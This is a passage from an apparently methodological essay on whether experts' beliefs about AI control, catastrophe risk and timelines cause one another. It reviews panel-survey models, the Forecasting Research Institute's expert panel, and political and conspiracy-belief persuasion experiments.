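The cross-lagged panel model predicts each belief from both beliefs at the previous wave:

control now = a₁ + b₁ × control before + c₁ × catastrophe before + error

catastrophe now = a₂ + b₂ × catastrophe before + c₂ × control before + error

"Control" is how hard someone thinks AI will be to control, and "catastrophe" is their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. The b's show how far each belief carries over from one wave to the next. The c's are the cross-lagged effects. If c₂ is positive, then among experts who gave the same estimate of catastrophe in one wave, those who thought AI would be harder to control tend to give higher estimates in the next. c₂ might seem to measure forward inference, and c₁ reverse inference. *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* (Usami, 2022) cites a review of 270 articles on two-way relations of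 this kind, in which over 90% of the statistical models were cross-lagged panel models.

Holding the earlier answer constant removes only part of the lasting difference between people. Suppose unease about technology affects both beliefs and never changes, with a loading of .5 on control and .8 on catastrophe. Neither belief affects the other, and everything else in each answer is random and new at every wave. Answers about control then correlate at .25 from one wave to the next, answers about catastrophe correlate at .64, and control correlates with catastrophe at .40, whether or not the answers come from the same wave. The cross-lagged effects are

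control on later catastrophe: (.40 − .40 × .64) / (1 − .40²) = .17

catastrophe on later control: (.40 − .40 × .25) / (1 − .40²) = .36

In a panel of 264 people, both effects would typically be statistically significant. A researcher might conclude that experts reason in both directions but mostly backwards, although in this example they don't infer either belief from the other. The false effects appear because a single answer is a poor measure of unease, so the other answer adds information about it. The catastrophe answer seems to lead only because it measures unease better.

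### Separating a person's usual level from her changes

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed that stable differences between people can mislead researchers about whether an effect exists, which variable dominates, and even whether the effect is positive or negative. Their alternative, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, first splits each answer into three parts:

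answer = average at this wave + this person's usual distance from the average + her deviation at this wave

The two cross-lagged equations then apply only to the deviations. The effect c₂ measures whether an expert who is more worried about control than is usual for them later gives a higher estimate of catastrophe than they usually do. In the example the deviations are random, so both cross-lagged effects are zero.

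This model needs at least three waves. In the example, estimates of catastrophe at the first wave correlate at .64 with those at both the second and third waves, because unease doesn't fade. If the older model were right, the correlation between the first and third waves would be only about .43. Researchers can't make that comparison with two waves, and 39% of the studies in the review that Usami cites had only two.

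The table shows what each explanation predicts for the deviations, assuming that any effect of one belief on the other appears after roughly the time between two waves.

| Explanation | Does unusual worry about control predict a higher estimate of catastrophe later? | Does an unusually high estimate of catastrophe predict more worry about control later? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared disposition | No | No |
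| Forward inference | Yes | No |
| Reverse inference | No | Yes |

If people reason in both directions, both answers are yes. The first row assumes that the disposition stays the same throughout the study. If an engineer becomes more anxious about everything for a year, both of her deviations may stay high for several waves, and the false cross-lagged effects can return.

### Why researchers still disagree

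*The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* (Hamaker, 2023) reports that the older model's defenders say many psychological theories concern longer-lasting differences. This point matters for AI risk. Suppose a researcher read about the shutdown problem in 2016, decided that AI would be hard to control, raised her estimate of catastrophe, and has changed neither belief since. That is forward inference, but in a panel that began in 2025 its effect would be part of her usual levels and would look like a disposition. So even if the random-intercept model finds no cross-lagged effects, experts may have reasoned from one belief to the other before the panel began.

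Some defenders of the older model would keep it but add answers from earlier waves. In the example with unease, adding one more wave lowers the false effects from .17 and .36 to about .10 and .21. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* rejects the defences of the older model.

The choice of model can change a study's conclusion. Usami fitted both models to six waves of data on 4,671 adolescents in Minnesota to see whether noticing more smoking in films predicted more smoking later, or the reverse. The cross-lagged effects differed between the models in size, statistical significance and sign. The random-intercept model fitted better, but its estimates were less precise. Usami warns that researchers seldom know whether a person's usual level accounts for all the unmeasured factors that affect both variables.

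The random-intercept model seems the better choice for testing whether people infer one AI belief from another, because inference happens within a person. However, it can only detect inferences that people make during the study.

### Timing, noise and news

The time between survey waves affects the result. Suppose half of any unusual worry about control wears off each month. Only 0.02% remains after a year, so an annual survey would miss almost anything it caused. Suppose instead that an expert reads about a failed shutdown test, becomes more worried about control, and raises her estimate of the chance of catastrophe the same evening. If both changes last, the next survey will show them together but won't show which came first. Shorter gaps make the order easier to see, but they leave less time for anyone to change their mind. Silber, Struminskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Methodological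 Aspects of Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture*, list a three-month gap as a limitation of their study for this reason.

Random error can also reverse the apparent direction, even in the random-intercept model. Take experts who infer catastrophe from control within the same wave, so that the two deviations correlate at .6. Deviations in control correlate at .8 from one wave to the next, and catastrophe has no effect on control. With perfect measurement, the cross-lagged effect of catastrophe on later control is zero. If the measured deviations in control have a reliability of .7, the estimated effect is

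(.40 − .50 × .56) / (1 − .50²) = .16

An expert's answer to a question about control is a noisy measure of her true view. Her estimate of catastrophe contains further information about that view, so it helps predict her next answer about control.

The STARTS model adds a separate term for measurement error. It needs at least four waves, and Usami cites advice that about ten may be necessary for stable results. With fewer waves, it often produces impossible estimates, such as negative variances. Asking several questions about control at each wave is probably more practical.

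A striking model release is what Coppock and Green call a "compound treatment", because it can change several beliefs at once. If a release raises everyone's worry by the same amount, the change shows up in the averages and doesn't bias the results. But some experts will react more strongly than others, and those experts may revise some beliefs faster than others. Suppose they shorten their timelines in the week of the release but take months to reconsider the chance of catastrophe. A quarterly survey would then show changes in timelines coming before changes in the estimated chance of catastrophe, even if the release affected each belief separately.

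Political scientists faced this problem when US-Soviet relations changed abruptly under Mikhail Gorbachev's perestroika reforms. Peffley and Hurwitz (1992) used a panel to follow individuals' attitudes through the change. Coppock and Green also cite studies of the September 11 attacks and the American tax revolt of the late 1970s, but of the three, only Peffley and Hurwitz both tracked individuals and directly addressed dynamic constraint.

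Unlike comparing averages, following individuals shows whether the people who changed one attitude also changed another, but not whether one change caused the other. Someone might come to trust the Soviet Union more and therefore want less military spending, or might draw both conclusions separately from the same news.

### Do people change their minds for good?

A panel can show which belief leads only if people change their beliefs during the study. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two accounts of how one person answers the same question over time:

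active updating: answer now = previous answer + new influences

settled disposition: answer now = fixed baseline + temporary influences

Suppose an expert's estimate of catastrophe is 5% in 2025 and 15% in 2026. If she is updating, the best guess for 2027 is 15%. If her disposition is settled, the best guess is the average of her two answers, 10%. Kiley and Vaisey combine the two accounts in one formula:

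expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here β is how well the first two answers predict the third, and φ is the weight on the second. A φ of .5 is consistent with a settled disposition, and values closer to 1 indicate lasting change.

They applied the formula to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three panels of American adults between 2006 and 2014, each three times over four years. For 75 questions, they found no evidence of lasting change, and most values of φ were between .5 and .6. When asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape, 257 of 2,259 respondents changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If these changes had all been temporary or mistaken, about 129 people would have given the new answer again at the third interview. In fact 147 did, so only about 18 people,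 less than 1% of the sample, provide evidence of lasting change.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reached a similar conclusion with a different statistical method. They analysed each question separately in each panel, for a total of 536 cases. A model of settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of cases, a model of active updating fitted better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive.

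These results may understate lasting change. Random error looks like a temporary change of mind, so it pushes φ towards .5. The formula also misses any event that shifts everyone's answers equally, because α absorbs the shift. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to evidence from longer panels that people's attitudes do change after major life transitions. According to *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, researchers have reached different conclusions partly because they ask whether people change rather than how much.

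Beliefs about AI may also be less settled than most of the beliefs in the General Social Survey. The highest φ was for confidence in the leadership of the federal executive branch. In the panel where the presidency changed hands between the first two interviews, φ was .95, because the question now referred to a different administration. All six questions about gay rights, a prominent issue at the time, also showed lasting change. "AI" in a survey question refers to more capable systems each year, and AI is constantly in the news. Lasting change therefore seems more likely in beliefs about AI than in beliefs about abortion, but confirming that would take at least three waves of answers about AI.

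Kiley and Vaisey also found that changes in social behaviour, such as going to church, lasted more often than changes in private attitudes. They suggest that social ties help these changes last. An engineer who joins an AI safety group might therefore keep her new views longer than one who has only read the arguments. That would fit the idea that people adopt a package of beliefs from a group.

In this research, a settled disposition is a stable tendency to answer one question in a certain way. It isn't necessarily shared across beliefs, and it could result from an inference someone made years ago. The method is applied to one question at a time, so it can show that a belief has changed permanently but not what changed it.

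### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that could supply suitable data. It has 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel in June 2025 and designed it around monthly surveys. In the first three waves, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and gave written reasons for their forecasts.

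In those waves, on questions that let experts express uncertainty, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%. With only a single answer from each expert, we can't tell how much of that disagreement is lasting.

The institute usually asks about new subjects in each wave. It first repeated a question in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The question was how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century"), and the rise of humans at level 10. Panelists give a probability for each level, and the institute uses these to calculate an expected level.

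The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers with those from the first wave, about nine months earlier. It matches the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves and also reports the change among the public.

| Group | Expected level in 2025 | Expected level in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
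| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17 levels. The share of experts who rated level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters rose from level 7 to level 8.

Individual answers changed more than these averages suggest. 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, but 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than that. Some of these people may have changed their minds for good, while others may have read the scale differently the second time. Telling the two apart would require a third answer from each person, as in Kiley and Vaisey's test.

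Asking people one question repeatedly can't show which belief moves first, because estimating cross-lagged effects requires measuring at least two beliefs over time. The scale also measures how large people expect AI's effect to be, not whether they expect it to be good or bad, so a panelist who moves from level 8 to level 9 may have become more hopeful about medicine or more afraid of losing control of AI.

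The panel's surveys have covered other relevant beliefs, but in different months. Wave 8 included the year by which most panelists would agree that AGI exists, and Wave 9 covered major risks. A researcher could check whether people with shorter timelines in Wave 8 gave higher estimates of catastrophe in Wave 9. But without an earlier estimate of catastrophe to hold constant, the correlation would be little more informative than one from a single survey. Without a later answer about timelines, the researcher also couldn't test whether estimates of catastrophe predict later timelines. Wave 10 moved on to possible benefits, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes.

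The 2023 collaboration between skeptics and concerned forecasters recorded estimates of the risk of catastrophe before and after the project. But with 22 people and only two occasions, it could not support a random-intercept model, no matter which other beliefs it measured both times.

To find out which belief changes first, the panel survey would need to include at least three questions in every wave: when AGI will arrive, how hard it will be to control, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Four waves would be a sensible minimum, each with two or three differently worded questions about control. Repeating a question about an unrelated danger, such as an asteroid impact, would help identify people who had started giving higher numbers for everything.

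Panelists may remember their earlier answers and stick to them, especially if they wrote an explanation. Kiley and Vaisey discuss this problem and the opposite one, that taking part in a survey can lead people to form or change opinions. The institute could assign panelists at random to repeat the questions every month or every six months. If both groups were equally worried on average but the monthly group's answers changed less from one half-year to the next, memory would be a likely explanation. The monthly answers would also help show which belief changed first when two changed within the same six months.

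The dates of individual answers matter too, because the evidence can change during or just after a wave. In Wave 4, which ended on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

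During Wave 8, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, about twice the figure when the survey opened. Researchers could check whether panelists who answered after that announcement differed in their timelines and other beliefs from those who answered before it. People who answer in the last three days may also differ in other ways, so the comparison would need their answers from earlier waves as a baseline.

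## What happens to related beliefs when a political belief is changed?

In an experiment, researchers can pick a belief, change it, and see what happens to the others, whereas in a panel survey they have to wait for people to change their minds and then work out which belief changed first. Most experiments of this kind concern politics. They test a claim from *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) about how people's opinions fit together.

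### Converse's packages

Converse thought that opinions could go together for logical, psychological or social reasons, and that the logical ones mattered least. Nobody can consistently want the government to spend more, tax less and improve its budget balance, yet Americans who favoured more welfare services also tended to be keener on tax cuts. A broad principle, such as the survival of the fittest, does not strictly imply the many particular opinions that its believers may think follow from it, because history contains too many different combinations of opinions. The Shakers withdrew from the world much as the Amish do, but they prized labour-saving inventions. By 1964 the American temperance movement looked like a natural ally of the small-town right, but eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left.

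Political beliefs can go together for two social reasons. First, people in similar positions in society have similar interests and information, which are a common cause of their opinions. Second, a few people fit ideas together and pass them on in "packages". People who receive a package easily learn which ideas go together, but fewer learn why. For example, Converse expected a very large majority of Americans to know that Communists were atheists, but doubted that more than a quarter would even try to explain the connection.

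Many voters don't pick up the full set of beliefs that usually goes with an ideology. In American interviews from 1956, only 2.5% of people relied on an abstract scale, such as liberal versus conservative, to judge parties and candidates. Another 9% mentioned such a scale but didn't rely on it much. One man called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for the working man, but he wanted private businesses to run electric power and housing.

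Someone who has learned two opinions as a package has no particular reason to revise one when an argument changes the other. Converse therefore expected little dynamic constraint among ordinary voters, though he had no direct evidence. However, one experiment he describes suggests that people can adjust related beliefs to fit each other on their own. McGuire scattered the parts of a few logical arguments through a long questionnaire for students, without pointing out that they were connected. When the students answered it again a week later, their answers were more logically consistent.

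### What a change in one belief can show

Coppock and Green use a causal diagram to show what an experiment can establish. The diagram links a treatment, two attitudes and an unmeasured belief system. For example, researchers could give people an op-ed against train subsidies, then ask about trains (the target attitude) and income tax (the non-target attitude).

Coppock and Green assume that nothing influences who reads the op-ed, that the attitude to tax doesn't affect the attitude to trains, and that neither attitude affects the belief system. They also assume that the belief system affects both attitudes or neither. Coppock and Green (2020), in their *Supplementary Materials*, sort the 32 possible diagrams by the result each would produce:

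| Attitudes that change | Possible diagrams | Diagrams in which the belief system passes the change on |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 3 | 0 |
| Non-target only | 6 | 0 |
| Both | 17 | 8 |
| Neither | 6 | 0 |

If only the attitude to trains changes, the op-ed must have affected it directly. The attitude to tax would also have changed if the op-ed had worked through a belief system that influences both attitudes, or if people inferred one attitude from the other. But one of the three remaining diagrams still includes a belief system that influences both attitudes and that the op-ed doesn't change, such as a fixed shared disposition.

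If both attitudes change, the result is ambiguous. In eight of the 17 diagrams, the belief system passes the change on. In six others, the target attitude directly affects the non-target attitude, which is forward inference. In the remaining three, the op-ed affects each attitude separately. These counts can't be read as probabilities for each explanation, because the 17 diagrams need not be equally likely.

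A change in the target attitude alone also supports a clear conclusion only if the op-ed doesn't push the second attitude up by one route and down by another, and if the sample is large enough to detect a small change in that attitude.

### Op-eds on trains, taxes, veterans and banks

Coppock and Green ran this experiment with four real newspaper op-eds, all libertarian. One argued for funding transport through user fees, one for a flat income tax, and one for replacing the government's health system for veterans with private insurance. The fourth defended Wall Street. Each participant read one op-ed or none, then answered four questions on each of the four topics. All the op-eds criticised government waste or interference in markets, so a reader could easily have applied one op-ed's reasoning to the other topics.

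Two of the three samples came from Mechanical Turk and Lucid, companies that supply survey participants. The third was an "elite" sample of congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and people in finance, 97% of whom read the news at least daily. The table gives effects in standard deviations, with spillover as a percentage of the effect on the target.

| Sample | People | Average correlation between topics | Effect on target topic | Effect on other topics | Spillover (95% interval) |
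|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 3,001 | .06 | 0.42 | 0.004 | 0.8% (−8.1% to 8.7%) |
| Elite | 2,181 | .22 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 6.4% (−25.7% to 26.2%) |
| Lucid | 2,524 | .00 | 0.245 | −0.02 | −9.4% (−24% to 5%) |

Pooling all three samples gives a spillover of 1.4%, with an interval from −8% to 6%. Of the 48 effects on target questions, 39 were statistically significant, compared with nine of the 144 effects on other questions. Chance alone would produce about seven significant effects among those 144, and none of the nine remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

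People might need time to work out what a new opinion implies. Coppock and Green questioned the elite sample again after 10 days and the Mechanical Turk sample after 10 and 30 days. The effects on target topics had faded somewhat but remained significant, and the effects on other topics were still close to zero.

This is strong evidence that one op-ed doesn't change people's general view of government. It is weaker evidence about where the correlations come from, because there was so little correlation. If changing one belief by one standard deviation changes another by .22 standard deviations, and nothing else links them, they correlate at .22. Inference could therefore account for the whole correlation in the elite sample while producing a spillover of only 22%, which is inside the interval. In the Lucid sample, where the topics didn't correlate at all, we would expect inference to produce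 no spillover on average.

Random error weakens correlations, which raises this benchmark. If each answer has a reliability of .7, inference would have to pass on about 31% of a change to produce the elite correlation, which is just outside the interval. But an op-ed on trains tests only inference from trains to other topics. If half the inferences run the other way, the expected average is about 16%, well inside the interval. So Coppock and Green's results don't rule out a fair amount of inference among the people who most resemble AI experts.

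### Closer issues

Their second experiment used topics that correlate at between .3 and .7. Participants said whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians, and for half of them the question specified employers with "deeply held religious convictions". The added phrase raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale among 1,087 people, and by 0.41 among 2,954 people in a replication. Everyone then answered questions about same-sex marriage and prayer in state schools.

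Those answers hardly changed. In the replication, support for a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage rose by 0.05 points, with an interval from about −0.12 to 0.22. If the beliefs were connected by a causal link of strength .5, we would expect a rise of about 0.2, which is just inside this interval but outside the intervals for the two questions about prayer. Coppock and Green describe all the spillovers as insignificant, although their table marks one in the replication as significant. Participants who had read about religious employers were 3.8 percentage points less likely to excuse officials with religious objections from issuing marriage licences to same-sex couples, the opposite of what we would expect if people kept their beliefs consistent.

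But the wording may not have changed anyone's belief about discrimination. Someone who thinks that religious employers deserve an exemption and other employers don't would answer the two versions differently without changing her mind, so there would be no reason to expect her related beliefs to change.

A third experiment, which Trump and White devised and Coppock and Green repeated, did change a belief. Participants saw a graph of American income inequality. For some, the vertical axis ran from 0 to 100, which made the rise look small, and for others it zoomed in on the data. The zoomed-in graph raised the share who believed that inequality had increased dramatically by 26 percentage points in the original study and 23 in the replication. Agreement that the economic system is fair fell by 0.18 standard deviations in the original and 0.07 in the replication, but neither drop was statistically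 significant.

Neither result is significant on its own, but together they provide some evidence of a spillover. Their weighted average is a fall of 0.10 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.21 to just above zero. The graph changed beliefs about inequality by roughly half a standard deviation, so the best estimate of the spillover is about a fifth of the direct effect.

Coppock and Green report a similar case in their supplementary materials. Americans are less willing to spend money on "welfare" than on "aid to the poor", and they tested whether reading one phrase or the other affected later answers. Participants who had read "welfare" were also less supportive of the government reducing income differences, by 0.24 points out of seven in one sample and 0.12 in the other. Neither difference was significant alone, but the weighted average is 0.15, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.28.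 Support for Medicaid, the health programme for poor people, didn't change. The word "welfare" may bring to mind things that affect both answers directly. Still, the evidence of no effect looks stronger for distant topics than for close ones.

### Pointing out the connection

Perhaps people would adjust their other beliefs if they noticed the connection. Keskintürk models this as a trade-off, with each belief on a scale from 0 to 1. A person adjusts a related belief only if

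λ × (difference between the two beliefs)² > c × k

Here λ is how much inconsistency bothers her, k is the effort of searching her memory for related beliefs, and c is 1 if nothing helps her and lower if someone points out the link. Suppose λ is 1 and k is .09. Without help, she adjusts only if the beliefs differ by more than .3. If pointing out the link halves c, the threshold falls to about .21. An argument that leaves the beliefs .25 apart would then lead her to adjust only if someone points out the link, and one that leaves them .15 apart wouldn't lead her to adjust at all.

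Keskintürk tested whether changing one political belief changes a related one in an experiment with 2,414 Americans, split into five groups. One group received information about income inequality and another about social mobility. Two more received the same information plus a sentence saying that some experts think the two may be linked. The fifth was a control group. The information changed beliefs about its own topic, but beliefs about the other topic didn't change significantly, with or without the added sentence. *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems*, the preprint of this study, concludes that people may update their beliefs largely within one domain at a time.

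With the cue, the estimated spillover was in the expected direction but very imprecise. Comparing groups of about 480 people gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations. If the information changed the belief it targeted by half a standard deviation, as the inequality graph did in Coppock and Green's study, the spillover would have to be over a third of that to be detected reliably. The inequality cue was also vague, since it didn't specify whether more inequality goes with more mobility or less. Most participants, when shown their answers on the two topics, called them consistent, so they may have seen nothing to correct.

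Coppock and Green asked people whether they generally preferred a smaller government with fewer services or a larger one with more, and then whether they wanted to spend more on education. In two samples, 30% and 24% of people contradicted themselves, mostly by wanting a smaller government that spent more on education. The researchers pointed out the contradiction to a random half of these people, then asked both halves about five other kinds of spending.

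Pointing out the contradiction lowered average support for spending among supporters of small government from .32 to .14 in the first sample and from .23 to .08 in the second, on a scale from −1 (cut all five) to +1 (increase all five). The samples had too few supporters of large government to give a clear result. So people can apply a general principle to particular cases when someone challenges them, although the supporters of small government still wanted slightly more spending on average. They may have just wanted to look consistent to the researchers, and Coppock and Green didn't report whether the change lasted.

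### Experiments that found spillover

Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, found changes in related attitudes. They ran two experiments, with 3,004 and 2,999 Americans. They estimated a network of attitudes from the first wave of answers and registered predictions about which ones would change. In the second wave, they tried to change attitudes to terrorism or banking in one experiment and to crime or banking in the other, while a control group received no message.

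The messages changed the attitudes they targeted and other attitudes too. Attitudes closer to the target in the network typically changed more, but the spillovers were small. In the interview with Grossmann, Brandt calls them secondary effects of persuasion that wasn't very effective in the first place.

A mediation analysis suggested that the message changed other attitudes by changing the target attitude, but such an analysis can't rule out that the message also affected them directly. A message about terrorism might frighten readers, and the fear might affect their views on the police or immigration without any inference. Attitudes that depend heavily on fear would also tend to have strong ties to attitudes about terrorism in the network. These strongly tied attitudes would then change most, just as they would if people inferred one attitude from another.

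The largest spillover comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The treatment group then talked for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, which argued against their evidence. The control group talked to it about an unrelated topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Among the 774 people analysed in the first study, belief in the chosen theory fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, on a 100-point scale.

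The participants also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after. Their average belief in the theories they had not discussed fell by 3.1 points, while the control group's rose by 1.6. The difference of 4.7 points is 28% of the effect on the theory they discussed. For theories that a participant had believed at the start, the difference was 6.1 points, or 36% of that effect, and most of this difference remained two months later.

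This is roughly what we would expect from the static correlations. The 15 ratings form a scale with a reliability of .90, which implies that two ratings typically correlate at about .38. But the match doesn't show that people inferred one belief from another, since a general suspicion of official accounts could also produce correlations of that size. If the conversation made people less suspicious, all the beliefs that depend on suspicion would fall together. If they all depend on it equally, less suspicion could account for about 4.7 of the 16.8 points, and the rest must be specific to the theory under discussion.

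The model also encouraged critical thinking, which people could apply to any conspiracy theory. In Coppock and Green's terms, the treatment may have directly affected the belief system or the non-target beliefs. Costello and colleagues say the psychological process is hard to confirm because every conversation was different and mixed arguments with social cues.

### Are central beliefs harder to change?

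If beliefs hold one another in place, those with the most connections should be the hardest to change. Converse defined centrality in a similar way. If a voter's favourite party turns against a policy she supports, she can change her mind about the policy or the party, and the belief she keeps is the more central.

Brandt and Vallabha (2023), in *Inter-attitude centrality does not appear to reduce persuasion for political attitudes*, tested whether central attitudes, meaning those closely connected to a person's other attitudes, are harder to change. They ran one experiment with 890 conservatives and two with 1,305 and 1,293 liberals. They used moral reframing, or arguing for a position in terms of values the audience already holds, such as presenting environmental protection to conservatives as a patriotic duty. Nine of the 12 attempts at persuasion worked, and central attitudes were no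 harder to change than peripheral ones.

A later set of studies, *Central attitudes in political belief systems are more resistant to change*, measured how central each attitude was for each person. In panels totaling 2,731 Americans, central attitudes were more stable over time than peripheral ones. In the experiments, arguments against central attitudes provoked more negative thoughts and feelings and were rated weaker than arguments against peripheral attitudes, but they were about as persuasive.

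It's hard to explain both results if other beliefs keep central attitudes stable, because those beliefs should also weaken the effect of an argument. Central attitudes might instead be stable because people regularly hear the same views from their friends and party, which would not stop a single argument from working at first. If so, the argument's effect should fade faster for central attitudes. *The relation between structure and dynamics in psychological networks of attitudes* raises a more basic doubt about whether we can use an attitude's position in a static network to predict what would happen if it changed.

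### What could reconcile the results?

Whether a change in one belief spreads to another depends a good deal on how closely the two are related. The op-eds tested topics as far apart as trains and taxes, while Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt found the most spillover between closely related beliefs. Coppock and Green also expected more spillover between closely linked attitudes. They report that in an experiment by Broockman and Kalla, doorstep conversations about transgender rights also changed opinions on gay rights. But two questions may be so similar that they measure the same attitude, and then a change in both answers isn't spillover. "AI will be hard to control" and "we won't be able to turn a badly behaved AI off" may be such a pair.

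A larger first-stage effect makes a spillover easier to detect, because the spillover can only be a fraction of that effect. If 20% of any change passes to a related belief, a treatment that changes its target by 0.22 standard deviations, as the op-eds did in the elite sample, produces a spillover of 0.044 standard deviations. An experiment with one outcome question would need about 8,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the treatment changed its target by a full standard deviation, about 390 people in each group would be enough. Large changes may also be more likely to spill over, as Keskintürk's model predicts.

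Coppock and Green raise the related worry that an op-ed may persuade mainly people whose opinions are loosely connected, while people with tightly connected opinions resist it. The experiment would then miss dynamic constraint in the people who have it. They think the inequality graph partly addresses this, because it changed so many minds with so little effect on views about fairness.

Time seems less important. The op-eds produced no delayed spillover within a month, and the spillover between conspiracy theories appeared immediately. But participants in the op-ed experiments may never have thought about the topics again, so these results are weak evidence about people who argue about a subject every day.

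The difference is probably due in part to some treatments addressing several beliefs at once. A conversation that teaches people to question evidence is much broader than an op-ed about trains. But the four op-eds had a common theme too, and it wasn't enough to change opinions on the other topics. A common theme may matter only when people can easily see how it applies.

Average effects can also hide changes in opposite directions. According to *The structure of mass political belief systems*, Baldassarri and Goldberg sorted American voters into three groups. In the first group, 33% of voters, economic and social views were either both on the left or both on the right. The second group, 40%, combined right-wing economic views with left-wing social views, or the reverse. The other 27% showed little connection between the two. Suppose an argument moves everyone to the right on economics, and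 the first group also moves two points to the right on social issues, while the second moves two points to the left and the third doesn't move. The average change on social issues is only about 0.1 points, even though 73% of people have changed their social views.

Published experiments may also make spillover look more common than it is. Keskintürk knows of at least a dozen researchers who have looked for dynamic constraint, usually with mixed or negative results, and says almost all such attempts go unpublished.

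### Where do the correlations come from?

If changing one belief doesn't change another, people aren't currently using the first as a reason for the second, so the correlation between them must have another cause. Coppock and Green suggest that political elites are consistent because party leaders, interest groups and commentators criticise them when they aren't. The correlation would then result from social pressure, which is close to what Converse meant by a package. The experiment on contradictions shows that such pressure can work.

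Another experiment shows how a single cue can add a belief to a package. Brandt describes to Grossmann how researchers told people which party supported a farm subsidy they knew little about. Participants came to see the subsidy as connected to the party and to almost all the other issues in the study, although nobody had mentioned a link with those issues. The experiment measured which opinions people thought went together, so it doesn't show that they would keep the whole package if one part changed.

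An absence of spillover is equally consistent with a shared disposition and a questionnaire artefact. The size of the static correlation cannot settle the matter either. Coppock and Green point out that if a treatment raised two attitudes by the same amount in everyone, the attitudes would be completely linked in the dynamic sense, but their correlation would not increase.

An absence of spillover also doesn't rule out inferences that people made years ago, which panels miss too. A voter who first opposed high taxes because she thought governments waste money may since have found many other reasons, so one more article about trains makes no difference to her view. Testing for such inferences would mean changing the beliefs of people who are still forming their opinions, but the op-ed experiments mostly reached adults who had formed theirs long ago.

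## What happens to other AI risk beliefs when one is changed?

The political experiments suggest that spillover is most likely between closely related beliefs. Beliefs about AI risk seem closely related, unlike those about train subsidies and income tax, because the chance of catastrophe depends partly on whether anyone can control an advanced AI. Several researchers have tried to change people's views on AI risk, but most either failed to change the target belief or didn't measure it separately.

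### Field's reading experiment

Field's survey of experts included a small experiment. The experts rated the nine statements, spent up to five minutes reading one of four randomly assigned texts, and rated the statements again. In the first text, Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, summarized the worries about AI alignment. The second was Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which warns mainly about technologies other than AI. The third was a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness". The fourth, a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, served as a baseline because it mentions neither AGI nor existential risk.

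Only 87 of the 111 experts continued past the reading. Afterwards, they agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that researchers should be concerned about them, but Field could not show that the texts caused either change. The changes were similar even between readers of the Aschenbrenner scenario and readers of the WIRED article. Field takes this as support for "robust, coherent and distinct worldviews" and suggests that people may be defensive.

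But the experiment can't test whether beliefs keep one another from changing, because the texts had no clear effect on the beliefs they were meant to change directly. If Russell's text didn't convince an engineer that off switches would fail, forward inference also predicts that her view of catastrophe will stay the same. The texts also didn't each target a single statement, so we can't clearly separate target beliefs from the others.

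The sample was also too small to detect a moderate effect. With about 22 readers per text, a comparison of two texts has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.84 standard deviations. Adjusting for each expert's earlier ratings would lower that threshold to about 0.5 if earlier and later ratings correlated at .8. Coppock and Green's op-eds changed opinions on their own topics by 0.22 to 0.42 standard deviations, so Field could easily have missed effects of that size. Some experts also gave specific objections, such as that the author had extrapolated naively from a graph. They may have been unpersuaded because they found the argument weak, rather than because their worldview resists change.

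### A lecture at Harvard

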